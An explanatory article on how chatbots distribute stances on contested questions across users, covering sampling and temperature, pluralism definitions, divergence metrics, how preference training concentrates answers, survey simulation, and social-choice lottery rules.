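# One answer per conversation and the spread of AI answers across a population

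## What one user sees and what all users see

People disagree about many questions that evidence cannot conclusively settle, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants or whether it is wrong to eat meat. A survey can record that disagreement as percentages, but each person who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini receives one reply. If 60% of a country holds one view and 40% holds another, a reply that takes a side can take only one, and the user doesn't learn the percentages unless the reply includes them. The people who build a chatbot therefore determine what each user reads and, as a separate matter, the overall mix of replies across users, whether or not they mean to.

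A question is contested if informed people disagree about it and no one can conclusively verify an answer. A reply's stance is the side it takes on such a question.

### How one reply comes out of many possible ones

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) treat writing as repeated prediction. The software randomly chooses one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

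A token sampled early in a reply can determine which position the whole reply takes. Suppose many users ask a model, in the same words, whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the model's first word is "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so about seven in ten users will get a reply that argues for the ban, and about three in ten will get one that argues against it.

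Developers can widen or narrow the spread with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 55/45 at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make every reply to the same prompt identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that replies from commercial services are still not always identical at this setting.

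A model's answer distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer. Each conversation contains one draw from it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) estimates the distribution by sending a fixed prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, then grouping the replies that mean the same thing and dividing each group's count by the number of runs. In one test, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name the one best music album ever, without explanation. In 50 runs at a temperature of 0.8, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10%. At a temperature of 2.0, the split was 82% to 18%, and no third album appeared. Someone who asked once would probably have got *The Dark Side of the Moon* and could not have told whether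 the model gives that answer nine times in ten or every time.

Researchers who study these systems have the same difficulty. Reif, Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for *Beyond One Output* (2026). One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in the ChatGPT window, because rare behaviours would not show up otherwise. Another complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different model.

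### A 60/40 split and 1,000 users

Suppose 60% of a population holds view A on a contested question and 40% holds view B. These shares are the population distribution. If 1,000 members of this population, 600 who hold A and 400 who hold B, ask a chatbot the question, the answers they read depend on the policy its developer has chosen.

The developer can have the system always return the modal answer, which is the one the model finds most probable (A in this example). A stance lottery instead picks each user's stance at random, with probability 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A multi-view answer presents both positions in every reply. Aggregate calibration is a looser requirement than any of these, because it requires only that 600 of 1,000 replies favour A and 400 favour B, regardless of who receives them.

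| Policy | What one user reads | All 1,000 replies | Users who read only the view they already hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | A | 1,000 for A | 600 |
| Stance lottery | A or B, by chance | About 600 for A, 400 for B | About 520 |
| Multi-view answer | A and B | 1,000 with both | None |
| Aggregate calibration | A or B, by any rule | 600 for A, 400 for B | Anywhere from 200 to 1,000 |

The lottery's totals are approximate because the draws are random. The standard deviation of the number who get A is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5, so in roughly 19 rounds out of 20 the count falls between 570 and 630. The draws also don't depend on what users believe, so on average 360 of the 600 who hold A get A and 160 of the 400 who hold B get B, for the total of 520 in the last column.

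Models don't produce a lottery of this kind by themselves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an *instruction-tuned* model, one given extra training to follow instructions, gave the same answer in over 94% of calls even when told to spread its answers in set proportions. A developer who wanted a 60/40 lottery would probably have to make the draw in ordinary software and pass the result to the model.

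The wide range in the last row is easiest to overlook. A system that guesses each user's opinion and repeats it satisfies aggregate calibration perfectly. The 600 people who hold A read A, the 400 who hold B read B, and nobody reads the opposing view. A system also satisfies it by sending A to all 400 holders of B and 200 holders of A, and B to the other 400 holders of A. Then 800 people read only the view they reject, and the total is still 600/400.

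If pᵤ is the probability that user u receives A, the modal policy sets pᵤ = 1 for every user, and the lottery sets pᵤ = 0.6 for every user. Aggregate calibration requires only that pᵤ average 0.6 across all users, so the lottery is one of many ways to achieve it. The measure pᵤ does not apply to a multi-view answer, which contains both views.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Much of the research on these policies takes its vocabulary from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a research programme for "pluralistic" AI, meaning systems that can represent people with differing values. It defines a correct answer as one that somebody can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer is one supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that significant parts of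 the population agree with.

For a question x, the set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, W(x). (The term comes from political science, where it means the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning its output contains every reasonable answer and nothing else. If both views in the 60/40 example are reasonable, W(x) consists of A and B, so a multi-view answer meets the condition and a reply that argues only for A does not. Sorensen and colleagues mainly had advice-giving in mind, where a confident one-sided reply can sway the user's judgment, but also tasks such as writing mathematical proofs, where several approaches are useful. Deciding which views count as reasonable is a hard problem in its own right.

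Steerable pluralism concerns how a model responds when it is explicitly given an attribute a from a permitted list, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a political outlook. The model is steerable with respect to that list if, for each a on it, the reply M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. For example, when asked to reason from the outlook of people who hold B, it gives B accurately. The uses listed in the paper are mostly forms of customization, such as writing assistance, generating ideas, and mental health support that follows particular therapeutic values. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, also include personalization, which means changing replies according to what the system knows or infers about the user. The formal condition doesn't specify whether the user chooses a or the system guesses it, possibly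 without telling anyone.

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer with the same probability as a reference population G, so P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y. As Ziems and colleagues put it, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model should produce that opinion 70% of the time. The stance lottery meets this requirement.

But Sorensen and colleagues suggested using distributional pluralism to simulate populations, test survey questions before real respondents see them, and study the internet as a cultural artifact. In each case a researcher collects many replies and looks at the spread. A stance lottery applies a condition designed for that researcher to a member of the public who will read one reply. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled, so distributional pluralism may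 be unwelcome in settings such as customer support. They leave open whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match.

The authors add that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, as the 60/40 example shows. A model that gives both views every time cannot also give A alone 60% of the time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, therefore treats the three definitions as separate tests of whether the reply covers the supported views, whether it follows the stated condition, and whether the frequencies match. Passing one test is not evidence that a model will pass another.

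### Measuring the distance between replies and opinions

Researchers compare the frequencies using a divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Let P = (0.6, 0.4) be the population's shares of A and B, and let Q be the shares among the chatbot's replies. Under the modal policy, Q = (1, 0).

The simplest measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

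TV = ½ (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4

In words, 400 of the 1,000 replies would have to switch sides to match the population. The more common choice in this literature is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, here (0.8, 0.2). The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each answer and averages these logarithms, weighted by the first distribution:

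KL(P, midpoint) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.151

KL(Q, midpoint) = 1 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322

JS = ½ (0.151 + 0.322) ≈ 0.24

A divergence of 0.24 is large. With logarithms in base two, the result always lies between 0 and 1, and a lottery that came out at 630 to 370 would score below 0.001. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a survey question on which no option had more than 30% support. Asking a model directly gave a divergence of 0.169 from the human answers, and averaging the model's predictions over perspectives tied to age, gender and religion reduced it to 0.019.

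None of this shows what a particular user read. The divergence is zero whether all 1,000 users get their own opinion back or 800 of them get only the opposite one. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. The model reverses these percentages. The overall split is 50/50 for both humans and the model, so the total variation distance is zero, but it is 0.6 within each group. They offer this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

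Checking each group separately would expose that error, but it still would not measure what each person sees. A person who reads one reply for A receives the distribution (1, 0), at a distance of 0.4 from the population, and a person who reads one for B receives (0, 1), at a distance of 0.6. These distances are the same under any policy that gives one stance per reply. Even a perfect lottery matches the population only in the total across all replies, which no user sees.

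The measure also goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose an analyst sorts replies into "A", "B" and "both". The population's answers are then (0.6, 0.4, 0) and those of a multi-view chatbot are (0, 0, 1). These don't overlap, so the divergence is 1, the worst possible score, even though every user has read both sides. A survey that forces people to pick a side produces a different kind of answer from a chatbot that declines to pick one, so it is doubtful that a single number should compare them.

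### Three places where variety can lie

Replies can vary inside one response, between repeated requests by the same user, or between users. The album experiment by Garcia-Lorite and Merino has examples of all three. When they asked for the best album without demanding a single title, the variety was inside the response, a ranked list of four to seven albums. *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* led these lists and *The Dark Side of the Moon* generally came third or fourth, but *The Dark Side of the Moon* became the most common answer when the prompt demanded one title. The 90/10 split is variety between repeated requests. The distribution also changed when the prompt mentioned who was asking. *Abbey Road* overtook *The Dark Side of the Moon* at a stated age somewhere between 60 and 70, and at a temperature of 0.8 *Abbey Road* made up 64% of the replies to a user described as American.

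Replies can also vary less from one to the next while each one covers a wider range of views. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 controversial questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before and one after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They drew five replies per question and had GPT-4 label each one "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The earlier version mostly said yes or no and often changed its stance from one reply to the next. The assistant version gave "both" far more often and changed its stance much less. Llama 2 is an old model, but the distinction between variety across replies and variety within a reply does not depend on it.

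In a stance lottery, whether one user can see both stances depends on when the system makes the draw. If it draws again for every request, a user who asks the 60/40 question twice has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting opposite stances. If it draws once per user and stores the result, each user always gets the same stance and would discover the other only by comparing answers with someone else. Both versions produce about 600 replies for A and 400 for B when each of the 1,000 users asks once. Personalization also varies the stance between users, but it does so based on who the user is or seems to be rather than at random.

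## Why most users get the same answer, and how a population's spread can be recovered

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and most of the variety in its answers disappears in the later ones. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. People who disagree with one another wrote that text, so a model that predicts it well must give some probability to each side's way of finishing a sentence. The result, called a base model, tends to give varied answers to a contested question. The mix of answers follows the text, which gives more weight to people who publish more, so there is little reason to expect the proportions to match those of any population.

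Post-training comes next, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show raters pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind of reply that raters choose. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, uses the same comparisons without reinforcement learning. When a user asks a question, the software samples from the resulting probabilities, so if one answer has nearly all the probability, nearly every user gets it.

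### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2

Suppose raters compare a reply that argues for A with one that argues for B, and 60% prefer A. Developers use such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score r. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For a 60% preference, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If B's score is set to zero and the chatbot argues for A with probability q, the average reward is 0.405 × q. This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is to argue for A every time. Any positive gap gives the same result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the same point with raters who split 51 to 49.

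In practice developers hold the model back. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a number β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the best policy under this penalty. An answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are

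π(A) / π(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, the odds are about 58 to 1, and 98.3% of replies argue for A. The table gives this share for some other cases.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

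These are the values at the optimum, which real training may not reach. The calculation also depends on which replies raters prefer, and their preferences may differ from their beliefs. Someone who holds B might prefer a careful reply that covers both sides to a one-sided reply for either. If 60% of comparisons favoured the two-sided reply, the same arithmetic would concentrate the model's answers on that reply.

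Slocum and colleagues propose changing the standard penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point and keeps its answers varied, so that each effect has its own weight. At one setting, the trained model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split, apart from any tilt in the starting model. But in their tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, they got the best results somewhere between that setting and standard training. They suggest that accidental disagreement among raters may be one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and much of this is probably noise, which a method that preserves every split would also preserve.

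### Where in training the variety goes

Preference ratings can't be the only reason most users get the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked both base models and their assistant versions to spread their answers in set proportions, with 200 draws for each of five targets. The total variation distance between the draws and the target averaged 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their assistant versions. The assistant version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, according to its public description, and its distance was still 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model.

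The developers of another model, OLMo-2, released a copy from every stage of training. Its distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training with DPO, and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, therefore accounts for about two fifths of the increase. More training on ordinary text did not increase the distance. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions of extra tokens scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the assistant. The targets in these tests were artificial, and the base models were also unreliable, since all three failed on both five-option targets.

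Raising the sampling temperature does not undo the narrowing. Jang and colleagues found that gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave its top answer to some prompts more than a million times the probability of the second. Recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) had ten open models simulate many different people in two tasks, matching words with colours and judging which concepts are alike. Neither higher temperatures nor made-up identities produced as much variety as real people show. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than either, which suggests that some of the added variety had little to do with differences between people.

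### Concentration on real survey questions

The early evidence on opinions comes from OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave each option and compared the results with the answers of the US public and of groups within it. Models trained on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. The method became standard, though the models tested are long out of date.

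GlobalOpinionQA extends the approach to other countries, with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* uses a version with 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs. In 56.8% of the pairs, no option has more than 60% of respondents. The figure is 41.8% for a subset about health and the environment. Splits like the 60/40 one in the running example are therefore common, and a chatbot that always gave the most popular answer would contradict at least 40% of the people surveyed in more than half of all the pairs.

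The researchers tested four open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, telling each model only which country the question concerned. On questions without a dominant option, the models put too much probability on one answer. Across all the questions, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human results was between 0.32 and 0.42. This distance is usually the square root of the divergence, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies. Asking the model to consider several viewpoints before answering made the match worse for three of the models and left the fourth about the same. *Beyond Averages* (2026) also found that written-out reasoning narrows the spread, apparently because the model commits to a single justification.

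Some of the measured concentration may come from the test itself. The researchers took each distribution from the first-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. If the software applied that temperature before they read the probabilities, that alone would have turned a 60/40 split into 98/2.

### Whether longer answers contain the missing views

If post-training makes replies more alike but also makes each one cover more, users may lose less than the sampling tests suggest. Llama 2's shift from one-sided replies to "both", described earlier, is one sign of this. Lake and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's replies left out information that the base model's replies contained. They took 50 open-ended questions from community forums, such as who is the greatest woman in history, and drew five replies per question from the base model. GPT-4 rated how much of each base reply the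 assistant's reply already contained and, separately, how helpful the base reply was.

The assistant's replies contained most of what was in the base model's helpful replies. Base model replies with a lot of material missing from the assistant's tended to be poor, and some weren't answers at all. The assistant's replies were nearly four times as long as the base model's on these questions and about eleven times as long on the controversial yes-or-no questions. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly filters out bad material and gathers the rest into one response.

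That is good evidence against the idea that post-training simply deletes minority views, at least for this model. But another language model did all the grading, and the comparison could not count a view as missing if the base model never produced it. Replies also aren't always long. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the controversial questions were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2's and resembled one another even more. The section on multi-view answers covers how good two-sided replies are.

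### Asking the model for the percentages

After post-training, a model asked the same question many times mostly gives the same answer, so counting its answers shows little of a population's spread. The alternative is to ask once for the whole distribution, with a prompt such as "what percentage of Americans would choose each option?"

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. They read the probabilities of the answer tokens, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, asked the model for 30 simulated answers in one reply, or asked it for percentages. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would like to read. Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model they ranked. GPT-4's token probabilities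 were less accurate than a guess that every option is equally popular, with a distance of 0.550 compared with 0.363 (lower is better).

Meister and colleagues also gave the task to crowd workers. On the two American datasets, the workers' estimates of the percentages were off by 0.250 on average, and GPT-4's were off by 0.204. They were not impressed by GPT-4's smaller error, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other political party thinks, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

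Later tests produced the same ranking of the methods. Jang and colleagues used 100 OpinionQA questions and gave gpt-4o 100 descriptions of Americans that listed race, sex, age, education, income and party. They asked each simulated person for one answer and tallied the answers. In a check with 50 repeats, 57% of the person-question combinations produced the same answer every time. A single request for percentages, with no simulated people, gave estimates less than half as far from Pew's results as the tallies were.

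In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two newer Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Each time, the model received a real respondent's demographic profile and returned either one answer or a probability for every option. The researchers then pooled the results. Figures in the table are comparable only within a row, and lower is better.

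| Test | Measure | Single answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 | Total variation | 0.278 (string of 30) | 0.229 |
| Jang and colleagues, gpt-4o | Total variation | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Chen and colleagues, US attitudes | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| Chen and colleagues, values in 63 countries | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.23–0.38 | 0.037–0.046 |

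The last entry leaves out the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, because 85% of its replies in that format were unusable.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same pattern on nine tasks, except in Centaur-70B, a model trained on records of human behaviour. Centaur-70B came second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for percentages. So the weakness in sampling seems to come from how general assistants are trained, and other training can reverse it.

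A total variation distance of 0.22 is still a large error. On a question with two options, it would mean reporting 60% as 82% or 38%. Some of the success may also come from memory, since Pew and the General Social Survey publish their results and a model may have read them in training. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues used only survey waves from 2016 onwards, but they say this reduces the problem without eliminating it. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the results are accurate either. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that the distributions models generated for security surveys were stable across repeated runs but still differed systematically from the human results.

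Whether a developer should draw users' answers from such percentages is the subject of the next section.

### Simulating respondents and averaging them

Researchers can also have the model imitate many people and average the results. This failed in the test by Jang and colleagues, where each simulated person gave one answer. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the error by 21%, but it was still well above the error of a single request for percentages. Simulation works better when each simulated person gives a whole distribution.

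*Demographic Pluralism* takes this route. For each question and country, the method selects relevant attributes such as age, religion or education and uses public statistics to form groups, about 32 on average. It then writes several perspectives for each group, about 88 in all, takes an answer distribution from each and averages them. This reduced the distance from 0.32–0.42 to 0.27–0.29. Much of the gain came from allowing for disagreement within groups. For one model, in the countries where the researchers could check, the distance was 0.31 with one perspective per group and 0.21 with several.

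Richer descriptions of the imagined people don't necessarily help. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had 30 simulated respondents each state percentages for a demographic group, then averaged them. On one Pew survey, largely about gender, the total variation distance was 0.171 when the prompt contained only the question. Naming a single attribute, such as "You are male", reduced it to 0.130. Detailed characters that the model had inferred from real people's film reviews gave 0.176, which was worse than no description. People who write film reviews are not a representative sample of the public, and the model often guessed their age or politics wrongly. Results improved when the researchers supplied the true demographics or built the characters from other answers to the same survey, but a company with a new question in a new country may have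 neither.

A national figure can also be accurate when the predictions for individuals and groups are wrong. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model predicted individuals better than the table on the US survey, and on the World Values Survey all of them did much worse. The models also exaggerated how strongly identity predicts answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. Such errors can cancel out in the national figure, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups.

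A wider spread is not necessarily more realistic. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes a simulated sample whose answers to one question varied about a third more than real respondents' answers, but whose average was far from theirs. Someone looking only for variety would have wrongly judged the sample realistic.

### Which population to match

A survey researcher knows in advance whose opinions to match, but a company that serves many countries has to choose, and its choice can change which view is in the majority. Suppose country X has 100 million people, 70% of whom hold view A, and country Y has 900 million, 20% of whom hold it. Across both countries, 25% of people hold A. If each country counts equally, the figure is 45%. If four fifths of the chatbot's users live in X and the rest in Y, and users think like their compatriots, 60% of users hold A. Better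 measurement would make each figure more precise but wouldn't determine which one to use. The benchmarks don't require this choice because they score each country or group separately.

*Demographic Pluralism* reports that its averages came closer to the surveys when it weighted all groups equally than when it weighted groups by size. The differences were small, and the researchers attribute them to the model's larger errors on larger groups. They caution that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness, although the result could easily be mistaken for evidence of one.

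The data are also thin. GlobalOpinionQA covers 131 countries and 2,088 questions, but it has data for only 28,763 of the roughly 273,500 possible country-question pairs, about a tenth. For 17 countries, the researchers found no public records of individual answers with which to check the groups. Accuracy was also worse outside the United States in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where the divergence for stated percentages was about two to four times as high on the World Values Survey as on the American survey. The two surveys also differ in their questions and scales, so geography may not explain all of the gap.

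### Questions that no survey has asked

Surveys offer a fixed list of answers, but a chatbot asked what a city should do about homelessness may combine positions that a survey would treat as alternatives. Meister and colleagues kept to multiple choice because models sometimes refuse to write at length about controversial subjects, nobody had established how users ask for opinions in ordinary conversation, and grading long texts automatically is expensive and prone to bias. They acknowledge that models can express different opinions in free text from those they select from a list, so a good score on OpinionQA may be weak evidence of what users read.

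A collection of human texts written in response to the same prompt can substitute for a survey. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, convert every text into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A model covers a human response if at least one of the model's responses falls within a set distance of it. Five open models covered between 35% and 47% of the human responses on average, depending on the task, while a second, equally large group of people covered about 89%. The models missed unusual responses most often. A higher temperature increased coverage but also produced more texts unlike anything a person had written.

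The tasks were finding uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction, so the percentages don't carry over to political or moral questions. Applying the method to those questions would require many written answers to each one from people who represent the chosen population. Even then, coverage would measure only whether a kind of answer appears among the model's replies. A view held by one person in a hundred would count as covered whether the model expressed it once or in half of its replies.

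## Drawing a different stance for different users

A stance lottery randomly picks which side of a contested question each user reads. To run one, the developer has to make a choice at each of several steps.

### From percentages to a reply

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The developer first chooses a population, such as the city's adult residents, and finds or estimates the share who hold each view. The developer then rules out any views the chatbot should not argue for, however many people hold them, and sets probabilities for the rest. Each time a user asks the question, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the split is 60/40 in favour of the ban, a number below 0.6 selects the case for it and any other number selects the case against. The software passes the result to the model as an instruction, which the user normally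 doesn't see, and the model writes the reply.

The draw happens outside the model because assistants are bad at varying their answers in set proportions, but the model still has to argue well for either side. If its replies are detailed when they support the ban and weak when they oppose it, a 60/40 draw represents the ban's opponents at less than their 40% share.

The draw can also select a model instead of an instruction. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe proposals to train several reward models, one for each group of people with similar preferences, and to use each to produce a separate version of the chatbot. The software would then send each request to one version at random. Halpern and colleagues expect this to be particularly useful in creative work, where ordinary assistants tend to repeat a few highly rated replies.

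Developers also have to decide how long a draw lasts. If the model draws a new stance at every request, it may answer a follow-up question with the opposite stance, which looks like a contradiction. If it stores one draw per user, the user never sees the other stance. A draw that lasts for one conversation avoids both problems. In the 60/40 case, a user then has a 72% chance of having read both stances after three conversations and a 99% chance after ten.

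### Two rules for setting the probabilities

With two views, the obvious choice is to draw each with a probability equal to the share of people who hold it. With three or more, people also have second and third choices, which a rule can count or ignore. The candidate rules come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Random dictatorship picks one member of the population at random, with an equal chance for everyone, and adopts that person's first choice. Each view's probability equals the share of people who rank it first, so in the 60/40 case the rule produces a 60/40 lottery. If a survey records each person's answers to many questions, the software can draw one respondent and use all of that person's answers, so views that people tend to hold together stay together. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero,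 Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out that a base model already resembles a random dictatorship, but one in which people who wrote more text have a greater chance of selection.

A maximal lottery uses majority votes between pairs of views. For each pair, the margin is the share of people who prefer one view minus the share who prefer the other. To compare two lotteries, draw a view from each and average the margin over all the possible draws. A lottery p is maximal if this average is never negative, whatever lottery q it faces:

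pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every q

Here M is the table of margins. No single view or mix of views beats a maximal lottery on average in a majority vote.

Suppose a city is considering three plans for its centre. Plan A bans cars, plan B charges drivers a fee, and plan C leaves things as they are. The residents fall into three groups.

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
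| 25% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 35% | C | A | B |

Each group's ranking makes sense. People in the 35% group, for example, would rather have no restrictions, but they think a ban is fairer than a fee that only the rich can easily pay. But the majority preferences are circular. A beats B by 60% to 40% (a margin of 0.20), B beats C by 65% to 35% (0.30), and C beats A by 75% to 25% (0.50). This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied it.

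Random dictatorship simply gives 25/40/35. To find the maximal lottery, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three plans. The lottery must not lose on average to any plan on its own:

Against A: 0.50c − 0.20b ≥ 0

Against B: 0.20a − 0.30c ≥ 0

Against C: 0.30b − 0.50a ≥ 0

These conditions can hold together only if all three expressions equal zero, which makes b = 2.5c and a = 1.5c. Since the probabilities sum to one, c is 0.2, and the maximal lottery is 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets the most because C's margin over A is the largest.

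The first-choice mix of 25/40/35 fails the test. Residents comparing it with a policy of always recommending B would prefer B 52.75% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model in standard RLHF, which is fitted to comparisons, ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The scores here are 42.5% for A, 52.5% for B and 55% for C, so without the penalty that limits how far training moves the model, the chatbot would argue for C every time.

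| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Maximal lottery | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Standard RLHF without a penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Why a maximal lottery gives a 40% minority nothing

In the running example with two views, A beats B by a margin of 0.20. A lottery that gives B with probability q therefore loses to "always A" by an average of 0.20 × q. The only lottery that doesn't lose has q = 0, so every user gets A.

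The size of the majority makes no difference. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that when two groups are almost equal in size, the slightly larger group's view determines every reply. If a few people change their minds, every reply switches to the other side. A maximal lottery mixes its answers when majorities form a cycle or tie, but if one view beats each of the others, it always selects that view. Despite its name, it is a form of majority rule with a sensible way of handling cycles, and it does not provide proportional representation.

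Even when a maximal lottery mixes several options, a small change in the population can make their probabilities jump. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with two groups of people who rate three AI models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. Every preference in both groups has a margin of 0.6. If English speakers have 49% of the weight, the maximal lottery gives 49.5% to model 1, 1% to model 2 and 49.5% to model 3. At 51%, it gives 100% to model 1. The same arithmetic applies to stances, so a small error in estimating a population's make-up could determine whether a view gets half the replies or none.

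On real votes from LMArena, a website where people compare replies from different models, the maximal lottery also selected a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate in whichever group it serves worst. When voters were grouped by language, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models. It isn't proportional either, because it protects groups regardless of their size. If the holders of A and the holders of B were the two groups in the 60/40 question, the lottery would be 50/50, even if B's supporters made up only 5% of the population.

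Only random dictatorship follows the population's first choices, but it needs data that preference training doesn't usually collect. Kim and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons are not enough. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would in a second population where half rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B. But nobody in the first population puts B first, while half of the second does.

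Their own method works out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and builds a policy that gives each view at least some fraction of its share. In the three-plan example, the comparisons happen to determine the shares exactly. Everyone who ranks a plan first also prefers it to each of the others, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest share in any comparison. At most 25% can therefore put A first, 40% B and 35% C. These limits sum to 100%, so they must be the actual shares. In general, a developer who wants proportional replies would do better to ask people for their first choice.

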